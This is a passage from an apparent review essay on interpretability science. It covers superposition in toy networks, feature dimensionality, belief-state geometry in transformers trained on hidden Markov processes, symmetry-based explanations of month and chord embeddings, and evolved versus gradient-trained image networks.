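With more features, the arrangements become geometric shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important and equally rare features. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since the direction has a length near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for a dropped one. As the features became rarer, the networks used fewer dimensions per stored feature, but this ratio stayed at one half over a wide range of $p$, where the features formed opposite pairs.

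Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of stored features. Adding more available features made no difference once they far outnumbered the dimensions. So in this setting, the number of stored features is the width multiplied by a factor that depends on sparsity, which means that both the network's size and its inputs matter.

The results showing that exponentially many directions fit in a layer hold the number of active features fixed. Here that number grows with the total, because on average $pd$ features are active. Elhage and colleagues put this into the lower bound from compressed sensing and found that the width must be at least on the order of $d\,p \log(1/p)$. For a given $p$, the total number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about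 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they defined the feature dimensionality

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature of length 1 that overlaps with no other scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In the trained networks the scores clustered at a few fractions, each equal to the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by the number of features in it. Besides 1/2 there were 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

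Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. Some shapes split into simpler parts. For example, seven features in three dimensions form a pentagon and an opposite pair at right angles to it, so the five features in the pentagon each score 2/5 and the two in the pair each score 1/2, instead of all seven scoring 3/7.

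Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues add that features in the quadratic model by Scherlis and colleagues tend to form one large block, where the ReLU network would form several small shapes. For other networks, it seems much easier to predict whether features share dimensions than exactly which shapes they form.

Another problem with feature dimensionality is that it can give a feature the network has practically dropped the same score as one with a whole dimension to itself. Suppose a feature's direction has length $10^{-6}$ and is at right angles to all the others. The numerator is $10^{-12}$. The only nonzero term in the denominator is the feature's overlap with itself, also $10^{-12}$, so the feature scores 1. Shi and colleagues credit Scherlis and colleagues with the general rule that a feature scores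 1 exactly when it is at right angles to every other, whatever its length. The score is therefore only useful alongside the length.

Small errors in this formula can also change the conclusions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the toy experiments with 20 dimensions, up to 160 equally important features and three runs for each setting. When the features were always active, Bal classed all 160 as having a dimension of their own, which is impossible because the scores can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, 20. The error probably arose because Bal's formula has $W_i$ in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues have $\hat W_i$.

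The slip also affects Bal's suggestion that features share dimensions in an unfamiliar way at $p = 0.01$, where all 160 features scored about 0.08 despite having long directions. Multiplying by their average squared length of 1.40 converts this to about 0.11 on the original score. If 160 features divide 20 dimensions evenly, each gets 0.125, so the result looks like ordinary sharing among many features.

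Another of Bal's findings depends less on the formula. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, no feature has to share a dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps at $p = 0.01$, about 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the error was close to zero. A feature that is active 1% of the time appears in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn how to represent it. A researcher who stopped training early would have found superposition that neither the architecture nor the inputs required.

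### Features with unequal frequencies

Real features differ widely in how often they occur, which makes the predictions harder. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features with $p = 0.05$ and changed the frequency of one. When that feature became more common, the others moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. So the network can drop a feature that it would have stored if the others were equally rare.

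A network without room for every feature can drop frequent ones and keep rarer ones. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained small networks on five features with different frequencies and never found all five stored in two dimensions. When the features were equally important, the networks dropped some of the most frequent ones. One reader suggested that a frequent feature needs so much room to itself that storing several rare ones instead can reduce the loss more. In contrast, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that networks with 1,000 features tended to represent the more frequent features better.

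Jain's experiment had only eight runs per setting, and the set-ups differ, so the two results may be compatible. But predicting what happens to one feature requires knowing the frequencies of the others, so a simple rule like "keep whatever is most common" doesn't work here.

### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, but in real data many of them occur together. Elhage and colleagues tried simple correlations and found that when features always occur together, the network places them at right angles if it has room. With less room, it puts them side by side, and with even less, it merges them into one direction that represents their sum. Features that never occur together point in opposite directions, where they can't interfere.

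Sparsity affects this merging too. With three pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions, the network kept all six features apart, arranged in a hexagon, when each pair was active less than about 5% of the time. It merged one pair at roughly 5 to 15%, two pairs at 15 to 20%, and all three at about 25% and above.

Interference was mostly a problem to avoid in these experiments, but Prieto and colleagues showed that it can help when correlations are more realistic. The 10,000-word records behind their circle of months, called bags of words, came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training records covers 20 consecutive pieces of text, with very common words such as prepositions left out. The network was the same kind of ReLU network as in the toy model, and the researchers still knew what every feature was, but the features had the frequencies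 and correlations of real text.

Interference can help when two words always occur together. If a model stores both words in one dimension, each with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$, then each word contributes one half to its own reading and one half to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1 when the words are present. With independent features, the same weights gave McGrath's solution, in which neither feature can be read separately. Only the inputs are different here, and interference now supplies half of each correct reading.

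Real words are less strongly correlated, but the effect is the same. In the trained network, the direction for "Christmas" overlaps with the one for "December", so a text that mentions December raises the reading for Christmas. If all twelve months occur, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false reading for Christmas. When related words appear without the word itself, a negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false reading.

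The network needs this help to reconstruct some words. Given "Beatles" alone, it barely reconstructs the word. In real text, its reconstruction explains more than half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the surnames of the band's members. In 81% of the validation texts that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than it did from "Beatles" alone. If interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct a word best when it appeared alone.

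The network reconstructs "Beatles" fairly well from the words that appear with it, while using very little of its space for the word itself. This makes it harder to define how many features the network has stored, because counting directions of length 1 would miss "Beatles", while counting readable features would include it.

### Why weight decay and width matter

Arranging words by correlation also needs smaller weights. If a network stores $d$ features separately and uses the ReLU to remove the interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about $d$. The alternative is to keep only the $m$ directions along which the data vary most, as principal component analysis does, and let correlated features reconstruct one another. The matrix $W^\top W$ is then a projection onto $m$ dimensions. The sum of its diagonal entries is $m$, and those entries are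 the squared lengths of the features' directions. Therefore

$$\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^2 = m \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^2 \approx d.$$

For two words that always occur together, the squared weights sum to 1 instead of 2. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, they sum to 1,000 instead of 10,000. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the arrangement based on correlation. This explains why related words clustered again at a width of 800 once Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The arrangement reconstructs the data well only if most of the variation fits into $m$ dimensions, which is roughly true of word counts but false for independent features.

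Width also matters. Prieto and colleagues showed this with twelve artificial features whose correlations form a ring, so each feature is most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features according to the ring. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the weights no longer reflected the ring. The switch at six makes sense because twelve features form six pairs, and each pair needs one dimension. A network without the ReLU represented only the ring's main directions of variation and didn't form pairs.

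The inputs were the same at every width, so a prediction based only on their correlations would have been a ring each time, which was right for some widths and wrong for others. But without the correlations, there would have been no reason to expect a ring from the width.

In the bag-of-words networks, different groups of words make this change at different widths. As the width increased, the names of the months spread out until they were nearly at right angles to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. (Symmetry offers another explanation for the circle of months at smaller widths.) One network can therefore use several arrangements at once. At a width of 800, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' chosen standard even though they were in superposition, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

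Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete mathematical account of when networks learn each arrangement. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* supports the role of weight decay by showing that changing it altered the fraction of features that toy networks stored, with a similar pattern at several widths. Because weight decay is a training setting, architecture and data statistics alone don't determine how many features a network stores.

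### Predicting without a list of features

The greatest obstacle to applying these results to a real model is that they require knowing the true features in advance. The researchers invented the features in the toy model, and the features in the bag-of-words data are words by construction. An auditor of a language model can easily count how often "December" occurs in the training text, but to use the threshold formula they would need the frequency and importance of every property the model might represent, such as sarcasm in a sentence or an error in code. They would also need to know which properties occur together. Nobody has a list of these properties, and the list is a large part of what the auditor wanted to predict.

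Even a complete list of the inputs' visible properties might not be enough to predict a network's complexity. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the United States to predict the direction of one from the other (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for instance). Each pair appeared only once, so there were no correlations between cities for the network to use, and an analysis of the inputs would have found 1,000 unrelated names.

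The network still learned where the cities are. A linear probe trained on some cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others. When the researchers kept only the part of the representation that encoded the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only that part, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among four directions would give. The features that mattered were the two coordinates, which never appeared in the input. The network inferred them because the correct answers depended on them.

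## The case that inputs decide complexity, from the process behind the data

The cities' coordinates were part of the process that produced the training examples, though they never appeared in the examples themselves. So that process may be a better starting point for a prediction than a list of the features visible in the data. Someone who knows the process can work out what an ideal predictor would have to track, and expect a trained network to track the same things. For several artificial processes, researchers have derived the arrangement of the activations this way and then found it in trained transformers.

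### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a random process that produces a sequence of symbols. At every step, it moves to a new hidden state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

The three-state process that Shai and colleagues used in 2024 is a hidden Markov model known as Mess3. Its states are labelled A, B and C, and its symbols a, b and c. In one version, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol matching its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

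Even a predictor that knows all these numbers has to infer the current state from the symbols. Its belief state is a list of three probabilities, which it revises after each symbol using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with no information and sees an a. Its belief is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Before the next symbol, the process may move, so the probability of A becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and B and C get 0.26 each. If the next symbol is b, the predictor multiplies each of these by the chance that the state emits b:

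$$0.48 \times 0.2 = 0.096, \qquad 0.26 \times 0.6 = 0.156, \qquad 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.052.$$

Dividing by their total of 0.304 gives the new belief, (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). In general, if $\eta$ is the old belief written as a row, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting symbol $x$, then the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

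where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator just adds up the entries.

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing the symbol a moves every point into a smaller triangle closer to corner A, and b and c do the same for their own corners. After one symbol, the belief must lie in one of three smaller triangles. After two, it must lie in one of nine even smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs that an ideal predictor can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

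Shai and colleagues found this fractal in the transformer using linear regression. They had trained the network only to predict the next symbol, and its training data did not include the three states.

### Beliefs contain more than the next symbol

Predicting the next symbol does not always require the full belief, because different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next step. For example, suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, as in 011 010 011. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 and then 1 knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. For both observers, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has only a one-quarter chance of being 0 for the second.

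Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next symbol can keep belief states distinct even when they lead to the same prediction. They tested this on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. The final layer did not contain the predicted arrangement of these states, but the regression found it when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the represented ones ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-symbol probabilities accounted for 31%.

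This is probably because the network needs the full belief to carry information forward but only the next-symbol probabilities at the output, so the last layers can discard the rest. The theory predicts which distinctions the network will represent, but not in which layer. An auditor who looked only at the last layer would have missed most of these distinctions.

### One joint belief or five separate ones

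In both of these processes, the predictor tracks a single hidden state. Real data presumably come from many processes running at once, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of processes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked how a transformer handles this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small processes, or factors, side by side. Three were versions of Mess3 with three symbols each. The other two had four symbols each and no finite set of hidden states, but for these too, a vector of three numbers summarises everything the past reveals about the future. At each step, the researchers combined the five symbols into a single token, numbered from 0 to 431 because there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. The training data didn't indicate that each token stood for five separate symbols.

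A network could represent its beliefs about these factors in two ways. A joint code keeps a number for every combination of the five factors' coordinates. That makes $3^5 = 243$ numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because they have a fixed total. A factored code keeps a separate belief for each factor, in its own part of the space. Each belief varies in two dimensions, so the whole code needs only

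$$5 \times (3 - 1) = 10$$

dimensions. The factored code loses nothing if the factors are independent. If the beliefs about two factors are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then the probability that both are in their first state is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the other eight joint probabilities follow in the same way. When the next token arrives, the network can update each belief on its own, and the joint probabilities are still products.

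The researchers measured how many directions they needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. The joint code would need 135 and the factored code 10. The untrained network needed about 100. During training, this number fell below 10 and then settled at 11.

That network's residual stream was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint code. The decisive test used widths of up to 480, where the joint code would have fitted easily, but these networks also used the factored code. Width had almost no effect on the number of occupied dimensions, whereas the process behind the data predicted it to within one.

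The five beliefs also occupied nearly separate parts of the space. The researchers varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which dimensions the activations moved in. The dimensions measured for each factor added up to 14, while the factors measured together used 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation already appeared in the vectors the network had learned for the 432 tokens, before any layer had processed them. These vectors used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode each factor's symbols separately, with two for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor.

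The factors don't have to be independent for this to work. In another experiment, the five factors formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it. The predictor receives those symbols, so it can still update its belief about each factor separately. The network again settled at 10 dimensions.

### When the factored code is wrong

The results are less favourable to the inputs view when no factored code can be exact. Shai and colleagues replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. If a token is very unlikely given the predictor's belief about the first factor, it is probably noise and should have less effect on the belief about the second. This links the beliefs, so the best possible predictions require more than 10 dimensions.

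At every noise level, with up to half of all tokens affected, the networks first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near 10. With 10% or more, they slowly added dimensions as training continued, and their predictions improved. The number of dimensions therefore depended on the length of training as well as the data. The researchers take this as evidence that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored codes.

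Other architectures seem to share the preference only in part. On the same data, width did change the result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. They used about 10 dimensions at a width of 32 and about 16 at a width of 64, which is still far from the joint code.

### Agents that influence one another

*Transformers learn factored representations* covered chains, where influence runs in one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a small random machine with a memory. It receives a symbol, changes its memory and emits a symbol that becomes another agent's input. The paper proved that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the agents and sees all the symbols can keep a separate belief about each agent. This works because the agents influence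 each other only through the symbols, all of which the observer sees.

In one experiment, between two and five agents passed symbols around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent had three memory states and three possible symbols. The observer had to track each agent's memory state and latest symbol, which makes nine combinations and eight dimensions per agent. For $N$ agents, the factored code has at most $8N$ dimensions and the joint code at most $9^N - 1$. With three agents, these limits are 24 and 728.

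The beliefs came nowhere near filling these spaces. At the 95% threshold, the joint code would need 19 dimensions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The trained transformers stayed within one dimension of the factored code in all three cases, and for three agents, changing the width from 60 to 240 made little difference. A 19-dimensional joint code would have fitted even at width 60, so lack of room can't explain why these networks didn't use it.

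A further experiment showed that giving a network less to observe can make its internal code more complex. Ehrlich and colleagues used two agents with five memory states each and hid one agent's symbols. The observer then has to infer the hidden symbols, and its beliefs about the two agents' memories depend on each other, so it can no longer track them separately. An exact calculation for one pair of agents gave 8 dimensions when the observer had both agents' symbols and 22 when it had only one agent's. Trained transformers used more dimensions than the theory required, averaging 16 in the first case and about 27 in the second, but the number rose in all ten comparisons, as predicted. These counts used a threshold of 95% of the variance. At 80%, there was no consistent difference.

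### Why untrained networks also score well

Ehrlich and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the agents' beliefs at different points in training. In one arrangement of two agents, the probes reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 for both agents before training and at least 0.998 by the end. A score of 0.83 alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to do Bayesian inference, because these networks reached it with random weights.

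This can happen with Mess3 partly because most of the predictor's information comes from the latest symbol. After an a, the average probability of state A is 0.6, and after a b or a c it is 0.2. For the version described above, these averages alone explain about 82% of the variance in the possible beliefs after two symbols, and somewhat less after longer sequences. An untrained transformer keeps the latest symbol in its residual stream because every layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Its random layers also mix in some information about earlier symbols. A probe can use this information to construct a fairly good belief even if the network hasn't computed one.

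As with any probe, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the belief or that training put it there. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs can't settle this. The shuffled scores stayed near zero in these experiments, but an untrained network that simply passes on the latest symbol would pass this test too. The useful comparison is with the same network before training, and training reduced the unexplained share of the variance by a factor of 40 to 280. The dimension counts avoid the problem because they don't involve fitting a probe to the predicted beliefs, and the input alone can't explain the fall from about 100 dimensions to 11 during training.

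Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the network used the beliefs by changing them. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence, wrote it into the activations, and checked whether the network's predictions moved to the values given by Bayes' rule. In their main experiment, the predictions moved about 98% of the way. Writing in a belief partway between the original and the replacement produced predictions partway between. These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the beliefs than a probe score would be.

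The edits did not work for every process. In two setups that included a two-state machine, they moved the predictions 69% to 90% of the way to the target in three cases and away from it in the fourth. The researchers don't know why. The directions a probe reads from were also not always the right ones to edit, because probes sometimes picked up faint copies of the belief that had little effect on the output. Successful edits required fitting a map from beliefs to activations instead of the reverse.

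### Why the months form a circle

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, but some properties of text are easy to measure. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the arrangement of words in a model's representations from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their explanation covers the circle of months in the bag-of-words network and similar shapes in language models.

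The derivation begins with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Then the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

shows which words attract each other. An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that, given enough dimensions, the embedding approximately places the words so that the inner product of two vectors equals the entry for those two words. The table therefore determines the geometry.

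Now number the months from 0 to 11, and assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Write $C(d)$ for the entry of two months that are $d$ apart, counting round the year. To find the coordinates, we need the eigenvectors of this table, which are the patterns over the months that the table only rescales. Waves have this property. Multiplying the table by the wave $\cos(2\pi k j/12)$, which goes through $k$ cycles a year, gives for month $j$

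$$\sum_d C(d) \cos\frac{2\pi k (j+d)}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12},$$

where $d$ runs over all twelve shifts. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but these cancel, because a month $d$ later has the same entry as a month $d$ earlier. The same calculation works for the sine wave with $k$ cycles, with the same $\lambda_k$. Waves like these, sorted by frequency, are called Fourier modes.

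The cosine and the sine for $k = 1$ form a pair with equal strength. Together they give month $j$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right),$$

which is a circle with the months 30 degrees apart, in calendar order.

Whether this circle stands out depends on the values of $C$. Suppose $C(0)$ is 1 and the entry halves with each month of separation. Then $\lambda_1$ is about 1.98, $\lambda_2$ about 0.98 and $\lambda_3$ about 0.61. After centring, the circle accounts for 44% of the variance among the months, and the pair of waves with two cycles a year accounts for another 22%. A researcher therefore sees the circle in the two main directions, and the faster waves bend it out of that plane. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries in real text also fall off roughly exponentially with separation.

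For historical years, which don't wrap around, a similar calculation predicts an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, which aren't evenly spaced, the researchers had to calculate the waves numerically, and the strongest ones vary slowly across the map. They report that all three predictions agree well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models. Such waves can also be useful for computation, as in networks that learn modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

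The proof applies only to word embeddings, where a word has the same vector wherever it appears. Language models adapt a word's representation to its context, and the theory doesn't describe how. For example, when a prompt made it clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from one layer to the next.

### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They deleted the entries for pairs of months from a table of 25,000 words built from English Wikipedia, then calculated a 1,000-dimensional embedding. The months (excluding May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

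Other words still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the reverse. If many words depend on the time of year, the seasonal waves appear throughout the table. They grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' entries changes at most 144 of 625 million numbers. The researchers confirmed this explanation with small tables, where adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

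This robustness requires an embedding of limited width. An embedding with as many dimensions as words can reproduce every entry of the table, including the deletions. With fewer dimensions, it keeps only the strongest patterns, which many words share. The circle comes from the data, but the width determines whether the network learns this shared pattern or the individual entries.

### Other symmetries

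Shifting every month by the same interval is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalised the argument to any group of symmetry operations that is finite or, like the rotations of a sphere, compact. If the operations leave the table of word pairs unchanged, the group determines the basic patterns that make up the embedding, which for the months are Fourier modes, and the data determine only how strong each pattern is.

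Music provides a test with a more complicated symmetry. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposing a piece moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues made a table of how often each pair of chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales. They then averaged each group of entries that should be equal under the symmetry, which left 19 different values. This simplified table explained 82% of the variation in the original. They used it to predict two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, with the chords in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The chords' predicted positions matched the real embedding with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

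They found the same structure in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. However, they calculated the prediction from ChordBERT's own activations, not from the chord counts. The result shows that ChordBERT's representations of chords have the symmetry, but nobody could have made the prediction without looking inside the network.

Stars and other celestial objects are a harder case. If the angle between two of them in the sky alone determines how often they are mentioned together, the symmetry operations are rotations of a sphere. The theory then predicts patterns in groups of three, five and seven. Storan and colleagues report groups of this kind in five of the seven language models they examined. They also built an embedding from four old astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total. Its positions matched the real sky with an average similarity of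 0.55, which is weak but about what they calculate a sample of that size should give.

### When nobody knows the process

The successful predictions of belief states all come from artificial processes that the researchers wrote themselves. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the pivotal next step is methods for finding beliefs without knowing the correct ones. No one knows what the hidden states of ordinary text are, or how many there are. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in general, but they concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training sample.

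Very general theorems don't remove this difficulty. Any distribution over sequences has a model of the kind Shai and colleagues used in 2026, and Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as two agents responding to each other. But these theorems don't determine how large the model or the agents' memories must be. A process can also have several such decompositions, and it isn't known which one a transformer will tend to learn.

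One argument that large models must use some kind of factored code is that a joint code would need too many dimensions. For twenty independent three-state factors, a joint code would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, more than any model could have, while a factored code would need 40. This makes factoring plausible for language models, but an auditor can't use it to predict the number of dimensions without knowing how many factors there are. If there are too many factors to fit at right angles, they would also have to share dimensions in superposition, which these experiments did not test.

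A more promising reply is that a prediction may not need the whole process. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to use summary quantities in a similar way. For example, the circle of months follows from counts of word pairs, which anyone with the training text can make. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has about 312 million pairs, a manageable number. Karkada and colleagues also cite evidence that language models learn such simple correlations before more complicated ones, so the simple ones may shape what the models learn later.

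Pair counts aren't always enough, though. In the process with two random bits and a third that compares them, any two symbols are independent. A table of pair counts would show no pattern, and an auditor who relied on it would predict that the transformer had nothing to represent. Yet the transformer represented the 36 belief states. Counting triples would reveal the pattern, since two thirds of all runs of three bits contain an even number of ones, instead of the half expected from random bits. But a vocabulary of 25,000 words has more than 15 trillion ordered triples, far too many to estimate their frequencies reliably from text, and some dependencies in language span many more than three words.

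Even where pair counts suffice, they predict less than the auditor needs to know. The researchers first chose a family of words, such as the months, and then predicted how the network would arrange it. Their method predicts how many dimensions the family mainly occupies, but not how many such families the network has learned or what it computes with them.

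## The case that training decides complexity

Knowing a network's architecture and the whole process that generated its data isn't enough to know its weights. On the training view, networks with the same architecture and data can therefore differ in how many features they use and how they combine those features.

Engineers choose and record some of what determines a network's weights, such as the size of the starting weights, the weight decay or the order of the examples. The rest is chance, mostly from the random values of the starting weights. Someone who knows the recorded choices could still predict the network's complexity if it depends on them. But if complexity depends on chance, two networks trained with the same recorded choices will differ in complexity, and an auditor would have to look inside each one.

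### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activations over all the pixels also form a picture, and together these pictures show everything the network computes.

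The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made altered copies of the networks that generated the favourites, occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. The site set no target. The pictures from which the skull was bred were symmetric long before they looked like a face.

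Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to draw the skull by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the second network's picture was practically identical to the first network's.

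The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 different activation patterns, and the other neurons only pass copies along. The network trained by gradient descent has far more patterns. Most are irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

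Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, such as once for each side of the face. It is entangled because computations that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture without changing a meaningful feature. The published figures show selected weights, but the researchers released the full set and say the selection is representative. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Networks with only ReLU neurons also developed disorganised patterns.

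Two checks make it unlikely that the trained network contains the same tidy features, simply rotated so that they don't line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and found only slightly more order. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the contrast remained. These checks don't cover every possible rearrangement of the features.

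### Search method or wiring

The comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. The evolved network also grew gradually from a small one, and people selected it by taste, without a fixed target. In a 2011 experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT finished Picbreeder images as targets. NEAT produced networks with more neurons and connections than the ones that had originally generated the images, so aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

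The wiring differs too, because the evolved network uses only a few of the connections that its layered version allows. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, drew the other weights at random and trained them by gradient descent. Many of the resulting features were symmetric, and the network was partly organised, so the wiring seems to explain some of the difference. The result was fragile, though, and when Kumar and colleagues trained the evolved wiring in its original, unlayered form, all three runs failed to draw the skull.

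Do and colleagues also produced more orderly features by starting with a full network, repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, and retraining the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three other pruning methods left the same number of weights but didn't produce comparably orderly features, so no one could have predicted the outcome from the number of weights alone.

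Depth also mattered. Each network was scored by changing its nonzero weights one at a time and counting the share of changes after which a vision-language model still judged that the picture showed the same object. The score peaked at a different depth for each of the three pictures and dropped when the network had more or fewer layers. But this is a loose measure of organisation, because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts as much as one that changes it meaningfully, such as by opening the mouth.

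In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent and the fixed target, and changed only what training rewards. They added a second network that tries to compress each neuron's activation pattern into two numbers and reconstruct it, and they penalised the main network for patterns that the second reconstructs badly. With this penalty, the main network drew nearly the same butterfly as before, using visibly more regular features. The regularity was judged by eye, but the result suggests that orderly features don't require an open-ended search. If so, how fractured a network becomes depends partly on what its training rewards, which engineers could record.

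### Does the difference matter?

If two networks give the same output for every input, their internal differences affect the output only when the networks are changed. Lehman and Stanley, two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They retrained each network on one region of the skull image until the mouth opened, retrained it to draw the original again, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, but the ordinary network's face gradually deteriorated, even though the researchers had searched for the architecture and training settings that best prevented this.

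Both kinds of network degraded badly when the new target was the skull with an X painted on one side, so the evolved network's organisation protects it only against changes that fit that organisation. Most of the other targets came from altering a single weight of the evolved network, which might have favoured it, so Lehman and Stanley made others with an image-editing program, including a skull with a smaller nose. The evolved network still forgot less, although some of the generated targets worked less well than others.

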